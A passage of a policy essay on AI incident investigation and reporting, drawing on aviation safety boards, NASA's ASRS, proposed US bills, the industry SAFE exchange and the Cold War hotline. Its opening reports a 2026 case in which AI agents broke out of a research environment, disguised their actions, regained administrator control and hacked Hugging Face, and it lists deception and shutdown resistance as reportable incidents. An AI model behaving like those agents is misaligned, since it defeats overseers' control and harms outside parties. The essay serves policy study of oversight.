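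But a rerun would not reproduce the original event exactly. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and the attack grew out of chance discoveries that a few of them passed on to the rest. Repeated runs could show how often impossible tasks lead to a breakout, but they could not prove what would have happened that week if every task had been solvable.

A record of what a model did, even with its reasoning, does not fully explain why the model did it. The model produces the reasoning as text, which can leave out what influenced its choice. For instance, agents worked hard to disguise their actions but made no effort to disguise their reasoning, which a scorer might also have read. Wijk and colleagues suggest that training or the ExploitGym paper might explain this, but say they are not sure.

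A defender of an AI board could reply that the NTSB establishes what the crew could see and hear, what the procedures required and who ignored the warnings, all without explaining the pilot's brain. An AI board could do much of the same now. It could have found that OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, let them share a service that did not keep them apart, switched off safeguards and carried on after early alarms. Those findings would be useful even if nobody understood the model's inner workings.

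That reply is strong, but investigators have less background knowledge about AI models than about people. When the NTSB judges how a controller should have reacted, it can draw on experiments with other controllers, and people's reaction times change little from year to year. A new AI model may behave differently from the last one.

The same difference affects repairs. OpenAI could cut the research environment off from the shared software service, block outgoing connections and shut down the main model and others derived from it. Shutting down a model resembles grounding a type of aircraft. But withdrawing the main model would not have been enough, because on 19 July agents running on a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator control of the service.

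OpenAI's plan also includes changes to how it trains models, and METR and Redwood were not allowed to assess the plan. Engineers can often test a redesigned aircraft part against the fault that caused a crash. The nearest equivalent for a change in training is to put the new model under similar pressure many times and watch what it does. However, a model that behaves well in every test may still meet a situation that nobody tested.

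## Why do pilots report their own mistakes, and would AI developers do the same?

An accident board can investigate only after an accident, whereas confidential reporting is meant to help people learn from smaller failures before one happens. Often, only the person who made the mistake knows about a small failure.

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 flew into a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and survived. The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975. In 1976, NASA took over handling the reports as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), so that pilots would not have to admit mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

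### What a pilot gets for owning up

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a licensed commercial pilot and former United Nations official, describes reporting his own mistake. He clipped the corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's instruction to stay out, and he thought he had permission to enter. The incident caused no harm, but a blocked transmission also preceded the Potomac collision, and reading about many harmless cases gives people a better chance of preventing a dangerous one.

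Accascina's account, together with a comparison in TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* (2026), gives the terms of the arrangement:

- The pilot sends the report to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and no commercial stake in the outcome.
- NASA removes the names. It returns the strip of the form that identifies the reporter and keeps no copy.
- If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it waives the fine, as long as the pilot did not intend the violation and reported it within ten days. This is limited immunity. The FAA can still put on record that the pilot broke a rule.
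- Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations earn no protection, and neither do repeat offenders.
- NASA publishes what it learns in a database and in a bulletin called *CALLBACK*, both open to everyone.

The exclusions make sense if the FAA offers immunity to get information it would otherwise miss. It would learn of an accident anyway, so it would gain little by offering immunity for reporting one. Protecting deliberate violations would let a pilot break a rule and then avoid the penalty by reporting it.

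A rough formula shows why even a selfish pilot would report. Let *p* be the chance that the FAA finds out anyway, *F* the penalty that a report would cancel, *s* the value the pilot places on other people learning from the mistake, and *c* the burden of reporting. The pilot has reason to report when *pF + s > c*. A controller may already have seen the violation on radar, so *p* is well above zero. *F* can include losing a licence, and the income that depends on it, for some months. *c* is little more than the time it takes to write the report, because NASA will not reveal who wrote it. Many pilots surely care about safety for its own sake, but they have reason to report even if *s* is zero.

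According to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, ASRS has received more than a million reports and no reporter's identity has leaked. TinyFish is an AI company and cites no source for either claim, so both are best taken as rough indications. ASRS is one of several reporting channels. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of staff, including dispatchers, flight attendants, technicians and the FAA's own employees.

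Even a million reports can't show how often a mistake happens. If reports of misheard clearances double in a year, pilots may have misheard twice as many, or they may have become more willing to report them after a crash in the news. To work out a rate, researchers need an independent way to estimate how many events went unreported, which they can occasionally find. Wei and Heim, for example, cite an estimate that FAA systems captured 91 per cent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. But bird strikes often leave physical evidence, such as a carcass or a dent, that misheard clearances don't.

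Reports are therefore useful for discovering hazards, but they are a poor way to measure whether a hazard is getting worse. They also don't help unless someone acts on them, and the FAA failed to act on its own data before the Potomac collision.

### A weaker record in hospitals

Voluntary reporting has worked less well in American healthcare. Dixon and Frase (2024) compared reporting in healthcare, transport and cybersecurity in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They found that healthcare's voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They blame the lack of a common framework, which left the sector with separate schemes.

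People outside the profession knew about some of the missing incidents. In a study of one emergency room that Wei and Heim describe, healthcare staff identified most of the new incidents, but patients, their families and the hospital's risk managers also found some. A scheme that took reports only from professionals would have missed those.

Most of these healthcare schemes were not close copies of the aviation model, so this evidence doesn't show that the model fails outside aviation. ASRS has one national recipient and an immunity that only a national regulator could grant. But the hospitals' experience does suggest that it is not enough to make reports voluntary and hope for candour.

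### Who would report AI failures, and to whom?

One argument for copying ASRS is that public records of AI incidents include few near misses. Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in 2023 that efforts to catalogue AI incidents rely on media reports, which come too late to prevent anything. The AI Incident Database, for example, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents in September 2023, according to Dixon and Frase. Members of the public had submitted them from press coverage, which seldom includes near misses. Shrishak wanted developers, designers and deployers to have incentives to report near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system like aviation's.

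Shrishak's case is stronger for AI agents. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that reports of near misses would be the most valuable, because nobody publishes anything when an agent probes a boundary and fails. He added that an agent's failure often leaves no flaw to patch, so the usual process for disclosing software vulnerabilities does not fit.

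The most developed proposal for a public body is a national hub for voluntary reports. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should run it, at a cost of $10–25 million a year. The memo gives NIST the role NASA has in aviation because NIST writes technical standards and does not enforce rules. Companies, researchers and the public could all report. The form would require very little information but accept as much as possible, and reporters could choose to reveal their names only to the hub's staff. Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, repeats the plan and argues that Congress should create the hub by law so that its promises of confidentiality would last.

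Croxton and colleagues argue that companies have reason to report because doing so builds public trust, wins favour with enforcement agencies and makes the whole field safer. As a further incentive, they suggest giving contributors earlier or fuller access to the data. The hope of favour conflicts with confidentiality, because an agency cannot favour a company it cannot identify. They also suggest that the hub's staff might pass relevant incidents to the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, while taking steps to limit retribution. Pilots would probably trust NASA less if it sent their reports to the FAA's lawyers, even with a request for leniency.

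Senator Mark Warner introduced a version of this idea on 21 July 2026, according to AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would give NIST a year to set up a system for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academics to report confirmed or suspected incidents. The system would have to preserve the confidentiality of any affected party. The bill would also require NIST's director to notify the Attorney General if a company released a frontier model without first giving the National Security Agency access to it. The company would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The notification duty is separate from incident reporting, but a developer might still hesitate to confide in an agency that can refer it for prosecution.

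Dixon and Frase doubt that any one kind of reporting is enough. Their "hybrid" framework would combine mandatory reports of certain incidents, voluntary reports of others and a channel for the public, all using the same basic categories. An independent agency would investigate the most significant cases.

Wei and Heim go further into the design. From nine industries, they derive seven choices that any reporting system has to make:

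- whether its goal is learning or accountability;
- who reports, and to whom;
- whether it covers safety, rights or security;
- how close to harm an event must come, from a mere hazard to actual damage;
- whether reporting is voluntary or compulsory;
- who may know the reporter's identity;
- what the recipient does afterwards, such as sharing the information or starting an audit.

Wei and Heim's most useful point is that the first choice, the system's goal, constrains most of the others. People who expect a fine will not volunteer information to the agency that imposes it, and a system that shields everyone who reports will not hold many people to account. Wei and Heim found that systems meant both to gather information and to hold people to account are rare in practice, and they suggest building a separate system for each goal.

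### SAFE

The proposal closest to operation comes from industry. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors included Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, announced the draft in *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) and cited ASRS as a model.

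Joining SAFE would be voluntary, but members would accept real obligations. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists the main reportable events. An AI system might enter someone else's system without authorisation, breach confidential information, or go on probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. Members would also report some near misses. The timetable is demanding:

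- Members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
- They would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- They would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate.
- They would give an update on repairs within 90 days.

SAFE would look for failures that recur across companies and recommend common controls. Governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

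Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's reporting system, ASRS, and compared the harness, the software through which an agent sees and acts, to an aircraft's flight recorder. The comparison mixes two separate parts of aviation safety. Flight recorders provide evidence for accident investigators such as the NTSB. ASRS relies on people's own accounts of what they did and why, and gives them no protection after an accident. SAFE would ask members for confidential reports, as ASRS does, and would also have them preserve the prompts, logs, permissions and credentials that accident investigators would want, but it offers them no immunity in return.

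ASRS offers pilots immunity only for unintended violations. Under the SAFE draft, by contrast, "intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and a member must report even if the AI system mistook a real target for a simulated one. That rule is sensible for gathering information about agents, which often seem to confuse the two. But the draft has much less about what members would get for reporting than about what they must do.

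In early September the alliance's website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments.

### Reporting as a legal duty

Some legislators want to require AI developers to report incidents rather than persuade them to do so. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would have the Secretary of Commerce decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would have seven days to report certain events and discoveries, and less time if serious harm were imminent. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 25 June 2026, and the House sent it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).

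The list is broad and includes a model's attempts to deceive its operators or resist shutdown, theft of model weights, and new capabilities that could help someone attack important infrastructure or build a biological weapon. It also includes near misses that would have become serious if not for luck or something else outside the developer's safeguards. It leaves out behaviour that appears only because a test was built to provoke it, unless the model is already in production or the behaviour suggests that it would do something similar there. A developer could spend more than seven days disputing whether that exception applies.

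The penalty for a violation could reach $2 million, and each day a violation continued would count separately. The Secretary could demand records and issue subpoenas to check compliance. The Secretary would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders of the most urgent reports. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, presents this deadline as a central feature.

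Moran's bill pairs this threat with generous protection. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, or obtain it through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand documents from the other. No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate or punish the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty. Agencies could still use it to prevent or reduce a danger to the public. The developer would remain liable for the incident if someone could prove the case from other sources.

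In July 2025, Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York were still considering bills then, and both have since passed laws. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

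Article 73 of the EU's AI Act sets a general limit of 15 days for reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The limit falls to ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But in July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no fixed number of days.

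The American proposals differ from ASRS in almost every respect that affects a reporter's decision:

| Scheme | Who reports | Who receives the report | What the reporter gets | Time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASRS | Individual pilots and other aviation staff | NASA | Anonymity, and no fine for an unintended violation | Ten days, to earn immunity |
| Hub proposed by Croxton and colleagues | Companies, researchers, employees, the public | NIST | Confidentiality, early access to data, a ban on retaliation against employees | None |
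| Warner's bill | Companies, public bodies, civil society, academics | NIST | Confidentiality | None |
| SAFE | Member organisations | The exchange itself | Confidentiality for the first report, shared lessons | Four business days |
| Moran's bill | Developers of designated models | Secretary of Commerce | A ban on using the report against the developer | Seven days |

### Would the bargain work for a company?

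In the formula for the pilot, immunity matters only because it cancels the penalty, *F*. But much of what an AI developer might report breaks no rule. If a model tries to deceive its testers and they catch it, the developer has usually done nothing illegal, so a promise not to punish it gives it no added reason to report. New reporting laws could change this a little, because governments could then offer leniency to companies that admit to breaching them. Voluntary reporting may therefore need regulation behind it.

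At the other extreme, some events may well be crimes. When an agent breaks into another company's computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July, the law against hacking may apply, though it is unclear who would be guilty. ASRS excludes crimes, so a faithful copy would have to refuse immunity for some of the gravest incidents. It would also have no immunity to give for harmless misbehaviour, so it could protect only those who report a fairly narrow set of unintended breaches of civil rules.

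A developer also has little to gain from confessing a mistake when the chance of discovery, *p*, is low. In a comment on CircleID, Justin Philip Flores pointed out that controllers and military radar operators can see what a pilot does without waiting for a report, whereas the public learned of the recent AI escapes only when the companies chose to disclose them. Accascina replied that SAFE would at least offer a common record where none exists. That is a fair argument for building the exchange, but it does not explain why a company would contribute an embarrassing secret.

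Flores somewhat overstates his case, since a victim can sometimes expose an incident, as Hugging Face did. But the near misses that Krell values most leave no victim, and the evidence may exist only in the developer's logs, where the developer may not have noticed it. A pilot generally knows within hours that something went wrong, whereas OpenAI took about a week to recognise the July attack in its own records.

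Companies also have more to lose than pilots when they report a mistake. The FAA can promise to waive its own fine, but no agency can promise that customers will stay, that rivals will not exploit the news or that an injured party will not sue. TinyFish notes that under the SAFE draft, regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights. A plaintiff's lawyer could therefore demand the detailed logs that members preserve to help others learn. This objection is sound, but an American company that expects a lawsuit already has a duty to preserve relevant evidence. The extra risk comes mainly from near misses that nobody would have sued over, and from written explanations of what went wrong.

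Removing names would also protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, and a report about a misheard clearance could come from almost any of them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If a report describes a large test of hacking agents in enough detail to be useful, readers in the industry will probably guess who ran it.

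Finally, the AI schemes have no agreed equivalent of NASA. Accascina argues that ASRS works because its intermediary is a public body with no regulatory power or commercial interest. He finds no such body in the SAFE draft, which builds the exchange around its own members. He would give public institutions a role in defining incidents and distributing lessons, and names the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that already tracks AI incidents, as one candidate. The Linux Foundation answers that SAFE would have independent governance and that no single vendor would control its findings. This might prevent one company from burying a report, but it would not reassure a developer that doesn't want any of its competitors to read one.

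SAFE's backers are relying on *s*, the wish to help others learn. Security teams already exchange warnings about hackers, and Julien Soriano, another vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people want to share. He may be right about the security teams, but praising a draft is easy, and warning others about an outside attacker is much easier than describing one's own failure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, makes a similar distinction between information sharing, which can be informal and shaped by mutual agreement, and incident reporting, which is formal. A company's willingness to share information of its own choosing does not yet show that it would report incidents it would rather hide.

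Cybersecurity is a doubtful precedent for relying on goodwill. Dixon and Frase found that the US government had been moving from voluntary cybersecurity standards towards mandatory reporting in selected areas. It would have had less reason to do so if the culture of sharing had produced enough reports.

### Can the bargain be repaired?

One solution is to offer the bargain to employees instead of companies. An engineer who misconfigured a test environment resembles a pilot much more than OpenAI does. Robusto and Croxton et al. both want protection against retaliation for employees who report dangers to the hub, citing claims that AI companies had used restrictive agreements to keep staff quiet. California's 2025 law already protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious risks.

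These protections are designed mainly for whistleblowers, who expose what their employer has done, whereas ASRS depends on people reporting their own actions. An engineer who admits to a mistake fears the employer more than the state, so the government has no penalty of its own to waive. Aviation addresses this through another FAA scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program, in which an airline, its staff and the FAA agree in advance to handle most reports without punishment. A similar agreement with an AI company would copy aviation more closely than most current proposals do. It would still need the company's consent, and the engineer's report could still reveal things the company wants to keep from its rivals.

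Another fix is to protect companies from liability. Moran's bill would do this without abolishing responsibility altogether, since a victim could not use the report but could still sue on other evidence. A similar rule keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of damages suits. This protection would considerably reduce the legal risk of reporting, though victims might struggle to find other evidence when the developer holds nearly all of it. Flores doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept immunity for AI companies after the containment failures of 2026. He has a point, since limited immunity is easier to defend for a pilot who misheard a radio call than for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

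The most promising answer is to use separate systems for mandatory and voluntary reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* reported a suggestion that companies should have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, while reporting near misses and operational failures would stay voluntary. Dixon and Frase favour a similar mixture. Aviation already works roughly this way, since aircraft operators must notify the NTSB of accidents, while ASRS collects voluntary reports of mistakes that did not cause one.

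A mandatory system can work even if companies would rather not report, as long as those that stay silent risk being caught. The power to inspect records in Moran's bill would help, as would outsiders who notice incidents independently. Voluntary reporting of near misses would still be harder to set up, because rivalry, lawsuits and small numbers are obstacles there too. It would probably have to start with engineers' mistakes and general types of failure, which can be usefully reported without identifying a company.

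The two halves would also need separate recipients if Wei and Heim are right that learning and accountability conflict. If Congress passed both Warner's bill and Moran's, developers would send voluntary reports to NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce, and could be fined by the Secretary of Commerce. Pilots' reports, by contrast, go to NASA, which is outside the FAA's department. Congress could copy that separation by sending developers' voluntary reports to an agency outside Commerce, but neither bill does so.

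## What did the Moscow–Washington hotline do in later crises?

The hotline between Moscow and Washington was meant to let leaders communicate during a crisis, when one government might start a war because it had misread the other or had not heard from it in time. Accident boards and confidential reports, by contrast, help people learn from something that has already gone wrong.

Slow messages had been a serious problem in October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. An official message between the two capitals typically took about six hours. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long letter offering terms for a settlement. American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode it, and a harsher Soviet message arrived before they had drafted a reply. On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles,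 and Radio Moscow broadcast his answer because that was faster than sending it through the embassies.

The idea of a direct link predated the Cuban missile crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) credits Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, and Jess Gorkin, a magazine editor, with first proposing it to American officials in 1958. PNND, a network of legislators who work on nuclear disarmament, dates the first drafts to 1954. The United States made a formal proposal in April 1962 and the Soviet Union submitted a draft treaty that June, but the talks stalled until after the missile crisis.

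### A teletype link

American and Soviet representatives signed the agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and the link opened on 30 August. It was a teletype, a machine that prints text typed at the other end, although films usually show it as a red telephone. The original proposal was for a telephone, but according to Simon and Simon, officials feared that a call would lead to hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, clumsy phrasing and mistranslation. Written messages gave leaders time to think about their replies. Each side wrote in its own language, and the recipient translated the message.

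The main cable ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, according to the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*. A radio circuit through Tangier was the backup. Operators tested the equipment every hour by sending neutral texts such as passages from literature.

The two governments agreed to add satellite circuits in 1971. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* required them to keep the original circuits running until both sides agreed to retire them. In 1984 they agreed to add image transmission. Email, chat and video came later.

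The leaders hardly used the link at first. eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool* reported that Howard Patrick, a linguist who helped operate the first machine, remembered an early message officially informing the Soviets of Kennedy's assassination. The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line* mentions only New Year greetings before June 1967. The State Department's *217. Editorial Note* treats a message of 5 June 1967 as the first substantive one.

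### The Six-Day War

In June 1967 Israel fought Egypt, Syria and Jordan. The war could have drawn in both superpowers, because the Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria while Israel looked to the United States for support. The State Department counts 20 hotline messages between the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, and President Lyndon Johnson. Simon and Simon count 19, plus a telegram between the two foreign ministers that the Americans relayed over the line. That telegram probably explains the difference.

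Neither Johnson nor Kosygin used the hotline before the fighting began. Egypt expelled United Nations (UN) troops from the Sinai in mid-May and closed the Straits of Tiran on 23 May, which Israel regarded as an act of war. The two leaders exchanged letters through ordinary diplomatic channels on 27 and 28 May, but Johnson's appeal for parallel action went unanswered.

Kosygin sent the first message about six hours after Israel attacked. He called for an end to the fighting and asked Johnson to press Israel, but did not say what the Soviet Union would do. Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet leaders had drafted the message before the war, possibly to gain time for the Arab armies. Kosygin had inspected the hotline machine in advance, and his message mentioned fighting only between Israel and Egypt, although Syria and Jordan had already joined in. This evidence is circumstantial, and Simon and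 Simon concede that Soviet leaders may not have known how far the war had spread.

The Americans were not well prepared. Their terminal was in the Pentagon, and the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had to have the line extended to the White House. According to the State Department's *245. Memorandum of Conversation*, Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recalled a year later that American operators had asked their Soviet counterparts how to address Kosygin, and that Johnson's first reply had therefore gone to "Comrade Kosygin". The Soviets wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. The published American text begins "Dear Mr. Kosygin", so Thompson may have misremembered, or the operators may have changed the greeting.

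On 6 June the hotline delivered messages faster than the Soviet government could act on them. Johnson wrote to Kosygin over the hotline that morning, supporting a ceasefire with withdrawal to the armistice lines, which was close to what Kosygin wanted. Kosygin did not answer for more than eight hours. Meanwhile the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a ceasefire without withdrawal, which his instructions allowed as a fallback. Thompson thought the Americans would probably have agreed to include withdrawal. The Soviet side therefore settled for less than Johnson had offered, partly because Moscow could not get instructions to its diplomats in New York quickly enough.

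Johnson's message of 6 June also complained about Soviet media reports that American forces were taking part in the war, and this complaint had a clearer effect. American diplomats had already objected to the reports without much success. Johnson told Kosygin, "you know where our carriers are". Moscow checked with its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported that no American planes had joined the fighting. According to Simon and Simon, the accusation then disappeared from Soviet media. But Kosygin did not tell Johnson about the inquiry, so American officials kept trying to rebut the charge.

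### What did the message about the Liberty achieve?

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, off the Egyptian coast. American carriers in the Mediterranean sent planes towards the ship. Moscow might have thought the planes were about to attack Egypt, so Johnson told Kosygin over the hotline that their only purpose was to investigate. Thompson later called this a very successful use of the link and said it had greatly impressed the Soviets.

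Declassified papers in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* make it possible to check how much the message could have done. In Washington time, the sequence was:

- **9:39 a.m.** The commander of the American fleet authorised his pilots to use force, including destruction, to protect the ship.
- **10:15 a.m.** A State Department official telephoned the senior Soviet diplomat in Washington and told him why the planes were coming.
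- **10:40 a.m.** The fleet commander ordered the planes back.
- **11:17 a.m.** The Americans sent Johnson's hotline message, which reached Moscow seven minutes later.
- **12:20 p.m.** Kosygin replied that he had passed the information to President Nasser of Egypt.

The hotline message thus reached Moscow 44 minutes after the order to turn back. Some planes may still have been in the air, but the message came too late to do much to prevent a misunderstanding about this flight. It was also not fully candid, because the pilots had permission to do far more than investigate.

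Yet Simon and Simon found that Kosygin first learned of the attack through the hotline, even though the Soviet diplomat in Washington had heard about the planes more than an hour earlier. That is good evidence that the hotline was faster than an embassy. Kosygin's reply also shows he was willing to pass on an American reassurance to Egypt. I think the exchange shows the hotline could work as its designers intended, but not that it prevented a clash on 8 June.

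### An ultimatum over the hotline

The most dangerous exchange came on 10 June, after Israeli forces had advanced into Syria. Kosygin wrote that if the fighting did not stop within hours, the Soviet Union would make "an independent decision", which might lead to a clash with the United States and "a grave catastrophe". He proposed to warn Israel that the Soviet Union would take necessary actions, "including military". Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure it contained the word "military". Saunders reports in *244. Memorandum for the Record* that Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, had never heard people speak so quietly in a meeting of that kind.

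Johnson's advisers worried that a polite answer might look like backing down, but he sent a calm one describing what his government had done to make Israel stop. Although the message made no threat, he also ordered the Sixth Fleet to sail towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms had pointed out that Soviet submarines would report the change of course to Moscow.

Kosygin insisted that Israeli forces were advancing on Damascus, and Johnson replied that Israel categorically denied it. The United States no longer had an embassy in Syria, so Helms tried to find out what was happening through friendly countries that did. According to Thompson, the televised proceedings of the UN Security Council helped to ease the tension by showing that Israel had agreed to any ceasefire arrangements the UN's representative suggested. Johnson included this news in his next message. The leaders exchanged six messages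 in just over three hours, and by then the fighting was ending.

It is hard to say how much Kosygin's ultimatum contributed to the ceasefire. The night before, the American secretary of state had urgently demanded that Israel stop. The American ambassador in Israel reported that Israeli leaders had already concluded that they needed an effective ceasefire when he received one of his later instructions to press them. He attributed their decision to American anxiety, the worsening mood in the Security Council and the danger of overextending their forces in Syria. Kosygin's threat had certainly added to the American anxiety, so it may have helped to end the war, but only by making a war between the superpowers more likely for a few hours. Simon and Simon call the ultimatum reckless and credit the outcome mostly to the Americans' level-headed response.

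### After 1967

Simon and Simon know of 11 times that either side used the hotline during the Cold War. When they wrote, scholars could readily access only the messages from the Six-Day War, so most judgements about the later uses rest on less evidence.

The two governments next used the hotline in December 1971, during a war between India and Pakistan. India was winning in the east, in what became Bangladesh, and President Nixon feared that it would go on to attack West Pakistan. He used the hotline to press the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to restrain India. After winning in the east, India declared a ceasefire in the west. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger believed that their pressure had saved West Pakistan, but historians have questioned whether India ever planned to conquer it. Nixon had also sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal and pressed the Soviets through diplomats,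 so the effect of the hotline message alone is unknown.

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, which led to one of the worst crises between the United States and the Soviet Union since 1962. Brezhnev used the hotline on 23 October to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire. The following night he sent the most threatening message of the crisis, warning that the Soviet Union might send troops on its own if the United States would not join it in enforcing the ceasefire. He sent it through the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, rather than the hotline, and Dobrynin passed it to Kissinger. The United States put its forces around the world on higher alert, and the Soviet Union did not send troops.

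President Carter used the hotline in December 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. Carter publicly rejected this explanation, and Soviet troops stayed for nine years. Faster communication could not have helped much, because Carter already understood what the Soviet Union was doing and objected to it.

The hotline played no known part in other crises. When the Soviet Union and its allies invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, Dobrynin told Johnson in person. A hotline can correct a misunderstanding only if someone realises there is one or thinks to ask. In November 1983 some Soviet officials seem to have feared that Able Archer, a NATO exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, was cover for a real attack. Historians disagree about how serious the fear was. American leaders learned of it only later,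 so they had no reason to send a reassurance.

### What did the hotline depend on?

*Modernizing Sino-U.S. Confidence-Building Measures* (Witherspoon, Wichterman and Singh, 2024) draws lessons from the Cold War for relations between the United States and China. It cites the negotiation expert William Ury, who named four things that make a crisis more dangerous: too little time, high stakes, missing information and few usable options. A hotline saves time and can supply some of the missing information, but that information is useful only if several other conditions hold.

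Over the hotline, a leader could make reliable promises only about forces he controlled. Johnson could make promises about American planes because he could order them to turn back, but he could not give orders to the Israeli army. On 10 June his officials told the Israeli ambassador that they had passed on Israel's claim that the fighting had stopped, and that American credibility with Moscow would suffer if the claim was false. A Soviet official at the UN told an American diplomat that he thought the situation was more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, because the United States and the Soviet Union could be drawn in by people they did not fully control.

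The leaders also have to fear an accidental war more than they want to deceive each other. Both governments feared one in 1967, so each had a reason to take the other's reassurances seriously. A government that wanted war could use the hotline to mislead its enemy. If Simon and Simon are right about Kosygin's first message, even a government that feared a wider war was willing to use the hotline to stall.

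It also helps if both sides can check what they are told. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow did not have to take Johnson's word about his carriers. But neither leader could show the other what was happening on the road to Damascus, so they could only exchange competing claims over the hotline.

Another condition is enough time to answer. Kosygin's ultimatum took four minutes to transmit and another 13 to reach Johnson in translation, and the Americans sent their reply 34 minutes later. The 51-minute exchange was fast enough because Kosygin had allowed "the next few hours". It would have been too slow after either side launched missiles, since a land-based missile could travel between the two countries in about half an hour.

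Simon and Simon argue that a fast link can also push leaders into decisions before they have the information they need from slower sources. In their example, a KGB officer had instructions on 10 June to find out informally how the Americans would respond if the Soviet Union intervened, but his lunch with an American official came too late to affect events.

Finally, the people at both ends need practice. The hourly tests kept the machines working and the operators ready, but didn't prepare the leaders. By 10 June Johnson and Kosygin had exchanged more than a dozen messages, which may have helped Johnson answer a threat calmly. Simon and Simon worry about the opposite danger, that leaders who use a hotline routinely will stop treating it as special. Two weeks after the war, Kosygin turned down Johnson's proposal for yearly summits, saying Johnson could always use the hotline. Routine use seems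 to me a less serious problem than lack of practice, because leaders can still make clear in a message that it is urgent.

### Would the crises have ended differently without it?

Nobody can observe how the June 1967 crisis would have gone without the hotline. When Johnson met Kosygin after the war, he thanked Kosygin for starting the exchange and said that they had "managed to alleviate the situation". Simon and Simon could confirm this only in part, and Johnson and Kosygin both had an interest in believing it.

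The best available evidence comes from comparing the hotline with other channels in the same crisis. News of the *Liberty* reached Kosygin sooner by hotline than through his own embassy, and Johnson's complaint over the hotline about the Soviet media worked after ordinary diplomacy had failed. Neither comparison shows that the hotline prevented a war. The 1973 crisis also suggests that the superpowers could sometimes manage without it, although by then their embassies had faster communications than in 1962.

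Even a tiny reduction in the risk of nuclear war would justify the hotline, because a teletype link and its operators cost very little compared with such a war. The argument therefore doesn't require proof that the hotline ever prevented one, and it is sound as long as the link does not create comparable dangers. The main reason to think it might is Kosygin's ultimatum to Johnson of 10 June. But Kosygin could have made the threat through an ambassador, as Brezhnev did with Nixon in 1973, and Johnson's calm reply would then probably have taken longer to reach Moscow.

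## Would an AI hotline between the United States and China be used?

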